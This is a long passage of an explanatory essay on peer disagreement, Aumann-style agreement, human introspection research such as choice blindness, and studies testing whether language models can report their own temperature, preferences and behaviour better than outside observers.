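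Van Inwagen himself finds the idea hard to believe, because he holds many philosophical views that able philosophers reject, and he would need a private insight in every one of these disputes. If the same quirk were responsible each time, he would have a better mind for philosophy than his opponents. If a different quirk were responsible each time, it would be quite a coincidence for one person to have them all, and for him to be that person. If he had ten such disputes, and in each had an even chance of being the one with the insight, his chance of having it in all ten would be one in 1,024.

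Van Inwagen concludes that he and Lewis more plausibly had the same evidence, so either both were rational or neither was. But if both were rational, their evidence favoured neither answer, and he might as well have chosen his by tossing a coin. He admits that he can neither answer this objection nor give up his views.

### Two detectives and two watches

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman argues that private evidence would not make it reasonable for believers and atheists to keep disagreeing about God, even if both sides had such evidence. He grants that each side may have some insight that it cannot share. But once they have talked, each also knows that the other side has one.

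Feldman compares them with two detectives investigating a crime that only Lefty or Righty could have committed. One detective has strong evidence against Lefty, and the other has equally strong evidence against Righty. Each is justified in believing her suspect guilty until she hears about her colleague's evidence. If the first detective still believes that Lefty did it, with no reason to think her evidence is better, she is favouring it just because it is hers. Feldman thinks both detectives should suspend judgement. He thinks the same of believers and atheists whose evidence is equally balanced, and he admits that this threatens his own atheism.

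In another of Feldman's examples, two people with equally good eyesight look at the same lawn. One sees the dean standing in the middle and the other sees nobody. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement, which seems right, but only because the lawn is open. Anyone with good eyes would notice the dean there, so failing to see him is strong evidence that he is absent. If they were looking into a wood, the second person could easily have missed him.

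Van Inwagen could say that his dispute with Lewis is more like looking into a wood, since he supposedly has an insight that Lewis missed. But Lewis was a brilliant philosopher who had examined the problem closely, so he was less likely than most people to have missed something. He had also reached the opposite conclusion, rather than merely failing to see a reason for van Inwagen's.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, asks what it would take to break such a tie. He imagines that his watch reads 4:10 and a friend's reads 4:20. Both watches are a year old, are the same make, and have kept good time. The disagreement gives him as much reason to distrust his own watch as his friend's, regardless of which one he is wearing.

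People can follow their own reasoning, but they cannot inspect a watch's mechanism in the same way. Christensen replies with two weather forecasters who have equal records and study the same data. Before they start, each would agree that if their forecasts differed, they would be equally likely to have made the mistake. Each also knows that her own reasoning would still seem convincing to her. When their forecasts do differ, the fact that her reasoning seems convincing therefore gives her no reason to change her mind about who is likelier to be wrong.

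Christensen concludes that a person may blame a disagreement on the other side only if she has a reason independent of her own reasoning about the disputed question. She may discount a father's opinion that his son is the best violinist in the school, because parents generally overrate their children, but she may not discount a friend's opinion merely because it differs from hers. Van Inwagen's appeal to his own insight fails this test, because his only reason for thinking Lewis lacked that insight was that Lewis disagreed.

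The rule still allows people to ignore absurd answers. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill equally and work out the shares in their heads. If one gets $43 and the other gets $45, both should become unsure. If one gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can safely stick to her own figure, because she has checked it against the total and her friend evidently has not. That check hardly ever goes wrong.

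Christensen also describes two people who, like the chicken sexer, cannot explain their judgements. Each can just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, without being aware of any calculation, and each is almost always right. One day a number looks prime to one of them and not to the other. It may still look prime to the first after she hears this, and her impression may well be evidence, as some philosophers hold. But she knows that her friend's record is as good as hers, so Christensen thinks she should become less confident.

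In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) denies that people should always give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. He agrees that two people whose equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees should not favour their own, but those two people have only the readings as evidence. Two jurors who disagree have each other's opinions and also everything they heard in court, and Kelly thinks what they should believe depends on all of it. In earlier work that Christensen discusses, Kelly argued that someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her belief when a peer disagrees.

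Christensen replies with the example of a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such things wrong. She may be in the other 1%, and her dose may be right, but she can't tell, so she has to ask someone to check it. The example is convincing against anyone who would ignore signs of their own error. But it is compatible with Kelly's main point, since a chick sexer need not disregard how the bead looked just because a colleague disagrees.

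Christensen's advice also applies to disagreements about that advice. In a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's volume, Adam Elga points out that people who always move towards their peers' opinions would have to move towards peers who reject this policy. Elga would make an exception for disputes about how to respond to disagreement. Christensen accepts that if half his philosophical peers read his paper carefully and remained unconvinced, he might have to become less confident of its conclusions.

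### Trusting one's own intuition

Ralph Wedgwood, in another chapter of the same volume, defends people who keep their moral views when others disagree. He thinks it rational to form a moral belief directly from an intuition, without first checking that one's intuitions are reliable, just as people believe what they see. Nobody can form a belief this directly from someone else's intuition. A man whose friend finds something appalling learns only that she does, and then has to work out what to conclude from that.

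Wedgwood denies that this is mere favouritism. A man who has a moral intuition is thinking about the act, not about himself. He thinks that the act is wrong and that his friend, who denies it, is therefore probably mistaken.

Wedgwood compares other people's opinions to litmus paper. People know roughly what makes the paper turn red, and they need no special rule to draw conclusions from its colour. They also know roughly when other people are reliable, and sometimes this makes it sensible to defer to them. But an opinion can also be a reason to think less of the person who holds it. If Wedgwood learned that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to get worse.

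This conclusion breaks Christensen's rule, because the only sign of the decline is that Wedgwood's future self disagrees with him. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said that the two camps differ mainly over whether a person may dismiss a disagreement because of the reasoning behind her original opinion. The torture example makes it attractive to say she may. Christensen could treat this example like the $450 bill and say that judgements against torture are especially reliable. But to show this independently, he would need a record of moral judgements checked against the moral facts, and nobody has one.

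In less extreme cases, Wedgwood's view can give the same answer as Christensen's. Wedgwood accepts that if someone thought beforehand that he and a colleague would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement, the disagreement itself cannot show that the colleague is wrong. Van Inwagen would therefore have to say that he never thought this about Lewis. However much he admired Lewis, he would have had to expect Lewis to be wrong whenever they disagreed about free will. Only his confidence in his own view seems able to support that expectation.

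Gurpreet Rattan, whose objection Lougheed reports, accepts that people initially trust their own intuitions, but asks why they should still do so after learning that a peer's intuitions differ. Lougheed adds that both sides of a dispute can appeal to their own intuitions. Wedgwood would not deny this, since he thinks both sides may sometimes be rational in keeping their views, although at least one is wrong. That may excuse each side for keeping its view, but it gives neither side a reason to think its own view is the right one.

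Another defence is that knowing about someone's evidence is different from having it. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that people who learn that someone else has evidence may not gain any evidence about the disputed question itself. Feldman's first detective knows that there is a file against Righty, but she hasn't read it. It would still be reckless of her to arrest Lefty without asking to see the file. If she knows how good her colleague's files usually are, she can also take this one into account without reading it, just as a hatchery manager can use a verdict without looking at the bead.

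The defence works better when nobody knows how good the evidence is. If a stranger tells an atheist that he has a strong sense of God's presence, the atheist does not know how often people with such a sense are right. But the atheist may not know how reliable his own sense of the matter is either. Whitaker describes a related difficulty, which he calls the parity problem. In a long disagreement between peers, each may realise that everything would seem the same to him if he were wrong.

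### When a track record breaks the tie

Chicken sexers can often avoid this deadlock because hatcheries keep records. Suppose half the chicks in a batch are male. A sexer who is 98% accurate on both sexes calls a chick male, and one who is 90% accurate on both calls it female. The first judgement alone would make the odds 49 to 1 that the chick is male, and the second alone would make them 9 to 1 that it is female. If the sexers' errors are independent, the combined odds are 49 to 9 that the chick is male, a probability of about 84%. The second sexer should accept this figure even if the chick still looks female to her, unless she has reason to think she is unusually good with this sort of bead.

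Even a small difference in accuracy breaks the tie. If the second sexer were 97% accurate, the probability that the chick is male would be about 60%. Christensen makes a similar point about two doctors who disagree about a patient. If one doctor knew that his colleague's reasoning was slightly more reliable than his own, he should treat the patient according to her diagnosis, even though only his own reasoning seemed convincing to him.

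A track record has to show who was right, so there must be a way to find out. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) uses the example of two copy-editors with similar records at a magazine whose strict style guide usually allows only one correct answer. Wedgwood's example is a friend who nearly always agrees with you about morality and has won the argument every time she disagreed. He thinks it would be rational to trust her intuitions over your own. That seems sensible, but a friend who was merely persuasive would have the same record.

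Van Inwagen and Lewis lacked even this, since neither persuaded the other. Richard Fumerton, also writing in *Disagreement*, suggests that a philosopher can discount his peers' opinions because philosophers are generally unreliable about such questions. He admits that this also casts doubt on the philosopher's own opinion.

When people have no record to consult, they tend to think well of themselves. Nathan Ballantyne, whose work Lougheed summarises, cites a study in which 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average. He also describes research showing that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves. So a person's feeling that he has the better insight is poor evidence that he does.

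### Agreeing by exchanging probabilities

People can sometimes use each other's private evidence without learning what it is. Suppose Ann and Ben both first think that a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each then gets a piece of evidence that they cannot describe, and the two pieces are independent. Ann's favours the claim by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and Ben's counts against it by 7 to 3.

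Ann says she is 80% confident of the claim, and Ben says he is 30% confident. Ben knows that Ann started at 50%, so he can work out that her evidence favours the claim by 4 to 1. He multiplies his own odds of 3 to 7 by 4 to get 12 to 7, a probability of about 63%. Ann can multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7 and get the same answer.

Splitting the difference would have given 55%, which is too low because Ann's evidence is stronger than Ben's. It would have been a bigger mistake if both had said 80%. The average would be 80%, but two independent pieces of evidence that each favour the claim by 4 to 1 make the odds 16 to 1, or about 94%. Averaging makes more sense when people have studied the same data, as Christensen's forecasters had, because a second opinion then adds no data and mainly helps to catch mistakes.

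The mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann proved a more general result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He assumed that two people have a common prior, that is, they would give everything the same probability if neither had any private information. He also assumed that their present probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know the figures, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two probabilities must then be the same.

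The proof starts with a list of every situation that is possible given Ann and Ben's common knowledge. Ann's private information divides the list into groups, and she can tell which group contains the real situation but not which member of the group it is. If it is common knowledge that she gives the claim a probability of 80%, she must give that figure whichever group contains the real situation. The claim therefore has a probability of 80% within every group, and so across the whole list. Ben's private information divides the same list into different groups, but by the same reasoning his figure must also equal the probability across the whole list, so he and Ann must give the same figure.

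Ann and Ben therefore cannot go on telling each other "80%" and "30%" for ever. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis (1982), considers two people who share a common prior and who could each have learned only a limited number of things. If they take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other, they will arrive at the same figure after a finite number of rounds.

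This can happen even when some announcements seem to add nothing. Suppose a card numbered from 1 to 9 lies face down, and the claim is that it is a 3 or a 4. Ann learns which of three groups the card is in: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. Ben learns which of three different groups it is in: 1 to 4, 5 to 8 or 9 alone. Each knows what the other could have learned. The card is a 1.

1. Ann knows that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so she says that the claim has a probability of one third.
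2. Ben knows that it is a 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says one half.
3. Ann says one third again.
4. Ben now says one third too.

Ann's second announcement changed Ben's mind although it was the same as her first. If the card had been a 4, she would have known at the start that it was a 4, 5 or 6. When Ben said "one half", she would have ruled out the 5 and the 6 and become certain of the claim. Since she didn't, Ben could rule out the 4.

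People who reach agreement in this way have not always shared everything they know. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and say how likely it is that both coins landed the same way up. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, although together they have seen enough to settle the question. This example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin landed heads 60% of the time, Ann would say 60% after seeing heads and 40% after seeing tails, so Ben would know from her answer what she had seen.

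### When the numbers mislead

The exchange works only if Ben can infer from Ann's figure how strong her evidence is. In the table, Ben starts at 30% and takes Ann's announcement at face value, as before.

| What lies behind Ann's figure | Ann says | Ben concludes | He should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that favours the claim by 4 to 1 | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| The same evidence, but she exaggerates | 95% | 89% | 63% |
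| Overconfidence: she is right only 60% of the time when she says 80% | 80% | 63% | 39% |
| No evidence: she started at 80% | 80% | 63% | 30% |
| Evidence that Ben had already taken into account | 80% | 63% | 30% |

Ben can correct for some of these problems if he knows about them. If Ann has a record, he can look up how often she has been right when she said 80%, and adjust her figure to match. If their evidence may overlap, he can ask where hers came from, although she may not know. Dishonesty is harder to correct for, because an exaggerated figure looks like an honest one, and Ann has a motive to exaggerate if she wants to win the argument.

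Different starting points are the most serious problem for disputes like van Inwagen's. If he had said he was 90% confident in his view of free will and Lewis had said 10%, both should have ended up at 50% if they had started from even odds and their figures were equally trustworthy. But neither could look up a record to check whether the figures were equally trustworthy, and they may have started from different odds. Wedgwood thinks equally rational people can have different basic intuitions, and Aumann's theorem does not apply to people with different priors. Van Inwagen and Lewis could therefore have exchanged probabilities indefinitely and still disagreed, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

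Feldman does not think this entitles them to keep their views. He argues that once people see that others have different starting points, they need a reason to prefer their own. He compares those who have no such reason to travellers at a fork that is not on their map. The travellers can reasonably choose either road, but they should not believe they have chosen the right one.

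## Do people know the reasons for their own judgements?

Van Inwagen could not say what his insight into free will was, but most people readily give reasons for their judgements when asked. Those reasons can be wrong even when the judgement is right. If the story about smell were true, every chicken sexer would be excellent at sexing chicks but very bad at explaining how they do it. A trainee could also describe exactly what he looks for and still get a third of his birds wrong.

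An expert's explanations therefore need their own track record. Compiling one is harder than keeping a hatchery's tallies, because nobody can directly observe what influenced her. Psychologists usually change one detail of a situation, check whether people's judgements change, and ask the same people what influenced their judgements.

### Stockings, detergent and spilled coffee

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by at a stall which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

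In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Over eight such tests, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them still remembered the words, but they said they had thought of Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

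People also blamed things that had made no difference. The noise of a power saw in the hall had no detectable effect on how students rated a film, yet 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Other students reversed cause and effect after watching an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw him behave coldly found his accent and appearance more irritating, and insisted these had made them dislike him.

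Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own judgements, they usually work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, much as they would for a stranger, and seldom look inward. Polanyi had said that people can know more than they can tell. Nisbett and Wilson added that people sometimes give explanations that go beyond what they can know.

If that is right, outsiders should be able to explain a person's judgements about as well as she can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then made four judgements about the applicant and said how much each detail had affected each one. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how much such details would affect their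 own judgements.

| Judgement about the applicant | Correlation between the women's reports and the real effects | Correlation between the women's reports and the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | .94 | .99 |
| How much they liked her | −.31 | .89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .14 | .84 |
| How flexible she would be | .11 | .77 |

The women knew what had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of .98 with the real effects. Everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence, so a woman could report this correctly without knowing anything special about her own mind. On the other three judgements, the outsiders did as badly as the women.

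Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct explanation should count as a sign of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Someone who passes this test may have privileged access, which means she can know about her own states in a way that an observer with the same facts about her behaviour cannot.

### How much the experiments prove

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also acknowledged that the people at the stall might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

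Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the stocking experiment shows only that people's choices correlated with position, not that position influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen more. If so, people may have favoured the last pair they looked at, wherever it lay, and were not quite wrong to deny that position mattered. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that this kind of research depends on how psychologists measure awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

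The experiment with the job applicant has a different weakness. Each woman read only one version of the file, and the "real effect" of the coffee was the difference between the average ratings of women who had read about the spill and women who had not. A woman who had read about it had never rated the applicant without it, so she had to guess its effect, as the outsiders did. It is not surprising that their guesses were similar. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) makes this objection to several of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. Each correlation in the table also rests on only five details, so the low ones could easily have come out differently. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own reasons.

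Despite these criticisms, the explanations people gave at the stall were still wrong. The stockings were identical, so their quality could not have been the reason for preferring one pair. The experiments show that people can be wrong about their reasons without noticing, but not that they usually are. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders also remains a good test, provided the person could answer the question from memory.

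### Defending a choice one did not make

In the experiments with stockings and job applicants, the psychologists could tell what had influenced a group but not whether any one person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and sometimes asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

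Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Including swaps they later claimed to have noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. When the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted a swap.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile when the picture they were holding showed a solemn woman.

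The effect extends beyond photographs. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people who chose between two jams or two teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes what seems to be a real case in which nobody spotted a mix-up over an eyewitness's identification until the defendant's solicitor reviewed the tapes for an appeal two years later.

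*Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss such changes when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account, which counts against the suspicion that participants were just bored or too polite to complain. Johansson and colleagues accept that most people would have caught the swaps at once if they had been looking out for them. People rarely look out for such swaps, because in daily life they nearly always get what they choose.

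Choice blindness does not show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. Someone who is holding the face she chose may well point to what attracted her. But a listener could not have used her confidence or the detail she gave to tell her explanation from one for a swapped face. Confidence and detail therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 in this experiment, which makes them worthless as evidence that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn against a similar mistake in judging the fluent descriptions that AI systems produce of a language model's internal states.

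### What people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon think that people are good at reporting what they are attending to but bad at explaining why they did something. On their account, what a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds only a few items, and she can report those items while she works or just afterwards. If someone asks her about something that was never in short-term memory, she has to infer an answer, and she may not realise she is doing so.

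People can report only some of the steps they take in mental arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report that she first worked out 7 times 45 and got 315. But she can't report how she knows that 3 and 4 make 7, because the answer just comes to her. With practice, more steps happen this way, so people get faster and have less to report.

Ericsson and Simon support this with experiments in which people sorted cards and said which rule they were following. In one, by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Reporting the rule is much easier than explaining why a face is attractive, since they had the rule in mind as they put the card down.

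Their account also makes sense of an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used as evidence against self-knowledge. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, he brushed past one cord and set it swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint when he asked how they had got the idea. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, and that the solution had come all at once to those who left it out.

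A chicken sexer's report that she looks at the bead should be fairly trustworthy, because she is attending to it. Heimer Carlson was answering a similarly easy question when he circled the critical area in each photograph. The sexers' belief that they match each bird against dozens of types is more doubtful, because it is a generalisation from thousands of quick judgements of which they remember almost nothing.

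Ericsson and Simon also recommend asking about particular occasions instead of general methods. The researchers who interviewed neonatal nurses asked about particular babies, which may be why they learned so much.

### Do experts know how much each cue matters to them?

Many experts can name the cues they use but may be wrong about how much each one matters. To test this, psychologists work out a formula that predicts an expert's verdicts from those cues, as Goldberg did for clinicians. The formula shows how much weight each cue has in her judgement, and they compare that with the weight she says she gives it.

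Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971. Most were about clinical psychologists interpreting personality tests or stockbrokers rating shares. Nisbett and Wilson report that every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between stated and measured weights. They were more struck that almost all the studies also found some agreement, because they had seen hardly any other evidence that people could report their reasons correctly.

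Clinicians and stockbrokers could describe with some accuracy how they weighed cues, but Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even this came from self-knowledge. Both groups learn in training how much weight each cue deserves, so they may have been repeating those rules. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If his answer predicted his own judgements as well as his description of his own weights did, that description would show no special knowledge of his own mind.

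In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind with members of the public instead of experts. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and were offered a bonus for accurately estimating how much each feature had mattered to that participant.

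| | Average correlation between the chooser's own report and the measured weights | Average correlation for an observer who saw the same choices |
|---|---|---|
| Homes to rent | .80 | .63 |
| Films | .57 | .32 |

In a second study of homes, the correlation for the choosers was even higher, at .86. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80 or higher. The choosers were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, such as whether they had used a single feature or several.

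The choosers and the observers had seen the same choices, but the choosers still did better. This suggests they had some privileged access, although they may also have drawn on memories of earlier choices that the observers didn't know about. Morris and colleagues think older studies underestimated people partly because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Only about 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants chose that way.

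The task also made it unusually easy for participants to describe how they chose. The features were named in a table, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. About half of the people in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to remember, though the others still did well. A stockbroker with a page of figures is in a similar position, but nobody has divided the bead into nine named features for a chicken sexer. She could know that she goes by its look without knowing how much its shape, shine and firmness each contribute.

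### Can explaining a judgement make it worse?

Asking an expert for reasons could also damage her skill. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. People who then described the robber's face in writing were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who did something unrelated. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing.

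In 2014 dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in two versions. When people described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up about 20 minutes later, describing him made them only 4 percentage points less likely to pick him out. When they waited 20 minutes, described him and then went straight to the line-up, they were 16 points less likely to do so. The effect is real, but smaller than the original figure and heavily dependent on timing. The robber was in every line-up, so it isn't clear whether describing him weakened people's memories or just made them more reluctant to choose anyone.

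Ericsson and Simon's account gives a reason to expect that explaining judgements does some harm. They argue that thinking aloud may slow people down a little but does not change how they do a task, whereas explaining makes them attend to things they would otherwise ignore. A chick sexer who had to justify each verdict before choosing a box might start looking at the wrong things.

Words can also help. Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet helped their novices, but it named the feature that mattered, while a witness has to describe a face without that guidance. The line-up experiments also tested memory for a stranger seen once, which is very different from a skill practised on millions of birds. Still, a manager can avoid most of the risk by getting a sexer's verdict first and asking for her reasons right after, while she still remembers what she saw.

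### When a wrong explanation should lower trust

Suppose a shop's buyer says she judges stockings by their weave, but an experiment shows that she prefers whichever pair is on the right. The shop should stop relying on her, because position has nothing to do with quality. Now suppose a chick sexer says she works by smell, but an experiment shows that she uses her eyes. Her explanation is also wrong, but the hatchery has no reason to stop relying on her, because the look of the bead does indicate a chick's sex.

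Often nobody knows what an expert goes by, but a good track record can still show that the expert's judgements are reliable. The sexer was right about 98% of her chicks during the years she held her mistaken belief about smell, so that figure already includes any errors the belief caused. Her verdict is therefore as strong evidence as it was before. This holds only while conditions stay the same. If she moved to a new hatchery and asked for better ventilation instead of a brighter lamp, her belief could start to make her less accurate.

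A wrong explanation matters much more when it is the only ground for trusting the expert. The engineer in *Kumho Tire* had no record of correct verdicts on burst tyres, so the only reason to trust his opinion was his account of his method. A wrong explanation also matters when the expert reached the verdict by the reasoning she describes. If a doctor works out a dose on paper and a colleague finds a mistake in the arithmetic, the colleague should not give that dose just because the doctor is usually right.

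For a skill like chick sexing, a manager can measure how much a wrong explanation matters by recording each judgement alongside the explanation given for it. Suppose two sexers, Rosa and May, each judge 1,000 chicks and describe the shape of the bead they saw. Each sexes 980 chicks correctly and describes the bead correctly 800 times.

| | Verdicts correct when the description is right | Verdicts correct when the description is wrong |
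|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 784 of 800 (98%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| May | 792 of 800 (99%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |

The manager can ignore Rosa's descriptions of the bead, because she is equally accurate about a chick's sex whether they are right or wrong. But when May calls a flat bead round, she is three times as likely as usual to have got the sex wrong, so he should ask someone else to look at the chick.

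## Does an AI system know more about its reasons than an outside observer?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, will explain almost any answer it gives. It learned to write from human text that includes many examples of people explaining themselves, so it could produce a plausible explanation even if that explanation had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people do much the same.

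Their test of comparing an explanation with an outsider's guess also works for language models. The outsider can be a second model, which researchers can give the same question, text and even training examples. If the second model describes the first as accurately as the first describes itself, the first model's self-report may be true, but it deserves no more weight than the outsider's description. The result depends heavily on how well informed the outsider is, which varies a good deal between experiments.

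### A sentence anyone can read

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. A higher temperature makes the text less predictable.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a sentence and then estimate whether its temperature was high or low. Gemini answered correctly, and they counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense because the temperature had helped cause the answer.

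But Gemini could have worked out the answer by reading its own sentence. Someone who concludes from her shaky handwriting that she is tired has learned something true about herself, but a friend could have learned it from the same page. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues compared models' estimates of their own temperature with estimates by other models. The models were no better at judging themselves than at judging each other, and neither kind of estimate beat chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the estimates followed the style of the text. A model that had to write a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature.

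### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the outside observer much more information. They asked models to predict features of their own future answers. A typical question was, in effect, "If you had to continue this list of animals, what would be the second letter of your answer?" The researchers then gave the model the list and compared its answer with its prediction.

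They trained Meta's Llama 70B on thousands of such facts about its own behaviour and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. They then repeated the experiment with the models' roles swapped. The test used new sets of questions, which the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Whose answers | Correct when the model predicts itself | Correct when the other model predicts it |
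|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the result. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after about 10,000 examples.

The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how often they would give different answers. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict that the second letter of its answer will be "a" 70% of the time. In one task, training a model on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23 points to about 9. Training a different model on the same behaviour reduced the gap only to about 21. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so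 the models could not have copied the frequencies from them.

These are modest abilities, and before training the models mostly did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they could not predict the length of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage on the more practical question of whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5%.

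### A closer outsider

GPT-4o may have been a poor judge of Llama simply because the two models tend to behave differently. A model nearly identical to Llama would be a better outside observer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made comparisons of this kind with 21 openly available models. Some were nearly identical, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

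The researchers measured each model's grammatical preferences directly by calculating which of two sentences, differing in one grammatical feature, it was more likely to produce. Then they asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched those probabilities more closely than they matched its twin's probabilities.

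Song and colleagues found that models had no such advantage over outside observers. They focused on 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, because a model can't show special self-knowledge on a question that every model answers the same way. The correlation between even a model's own stated preferences and its probabilities never exceeded .25. In a second experiment, they asked the models which of two words should come next, sometimes in strings of random words that had no right answer. Again, the models showed no special knowledge of themselves. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether measured by their stated answers or their probabilities, so they hadn't misunderstood the questions.

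This is good evidence that models don't automatically have access to the probabilities behind their own sentences. It is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, who had to train their models before any advantage appeared. Another of their experiments partly answers the objection about twins, because it compares a model with a very close relative, its own earlier version. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on answers by another company's model. This changed how it answered, but they did not teach it anything about the change. Where its behaviour had shifted, its predictions matched its new answers more often (35.4%) than its old ones (21.7%).

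### Preferences from a random number generator

Predicting an answer does not reveal the reasons for it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied reasons by training them into models. They invented 100 tasks in which a model chose on behalf of a character, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each flat had five features, including size and ceiling height, and a random number determined how much Macbeth liked or disliked each feature. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices for each character, but never showed the models the numbers.

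The researchers then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they were weighing each feature. The correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from the models' actual choices was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for the smaller model. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, answered the same questions, the correlations were .10 and −.01.

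Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters improved their reports for the other half, which then had correlations of about .75 with the models' actual weights. Their reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them also improved, with correlations rising from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. These correlations are not far below the .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

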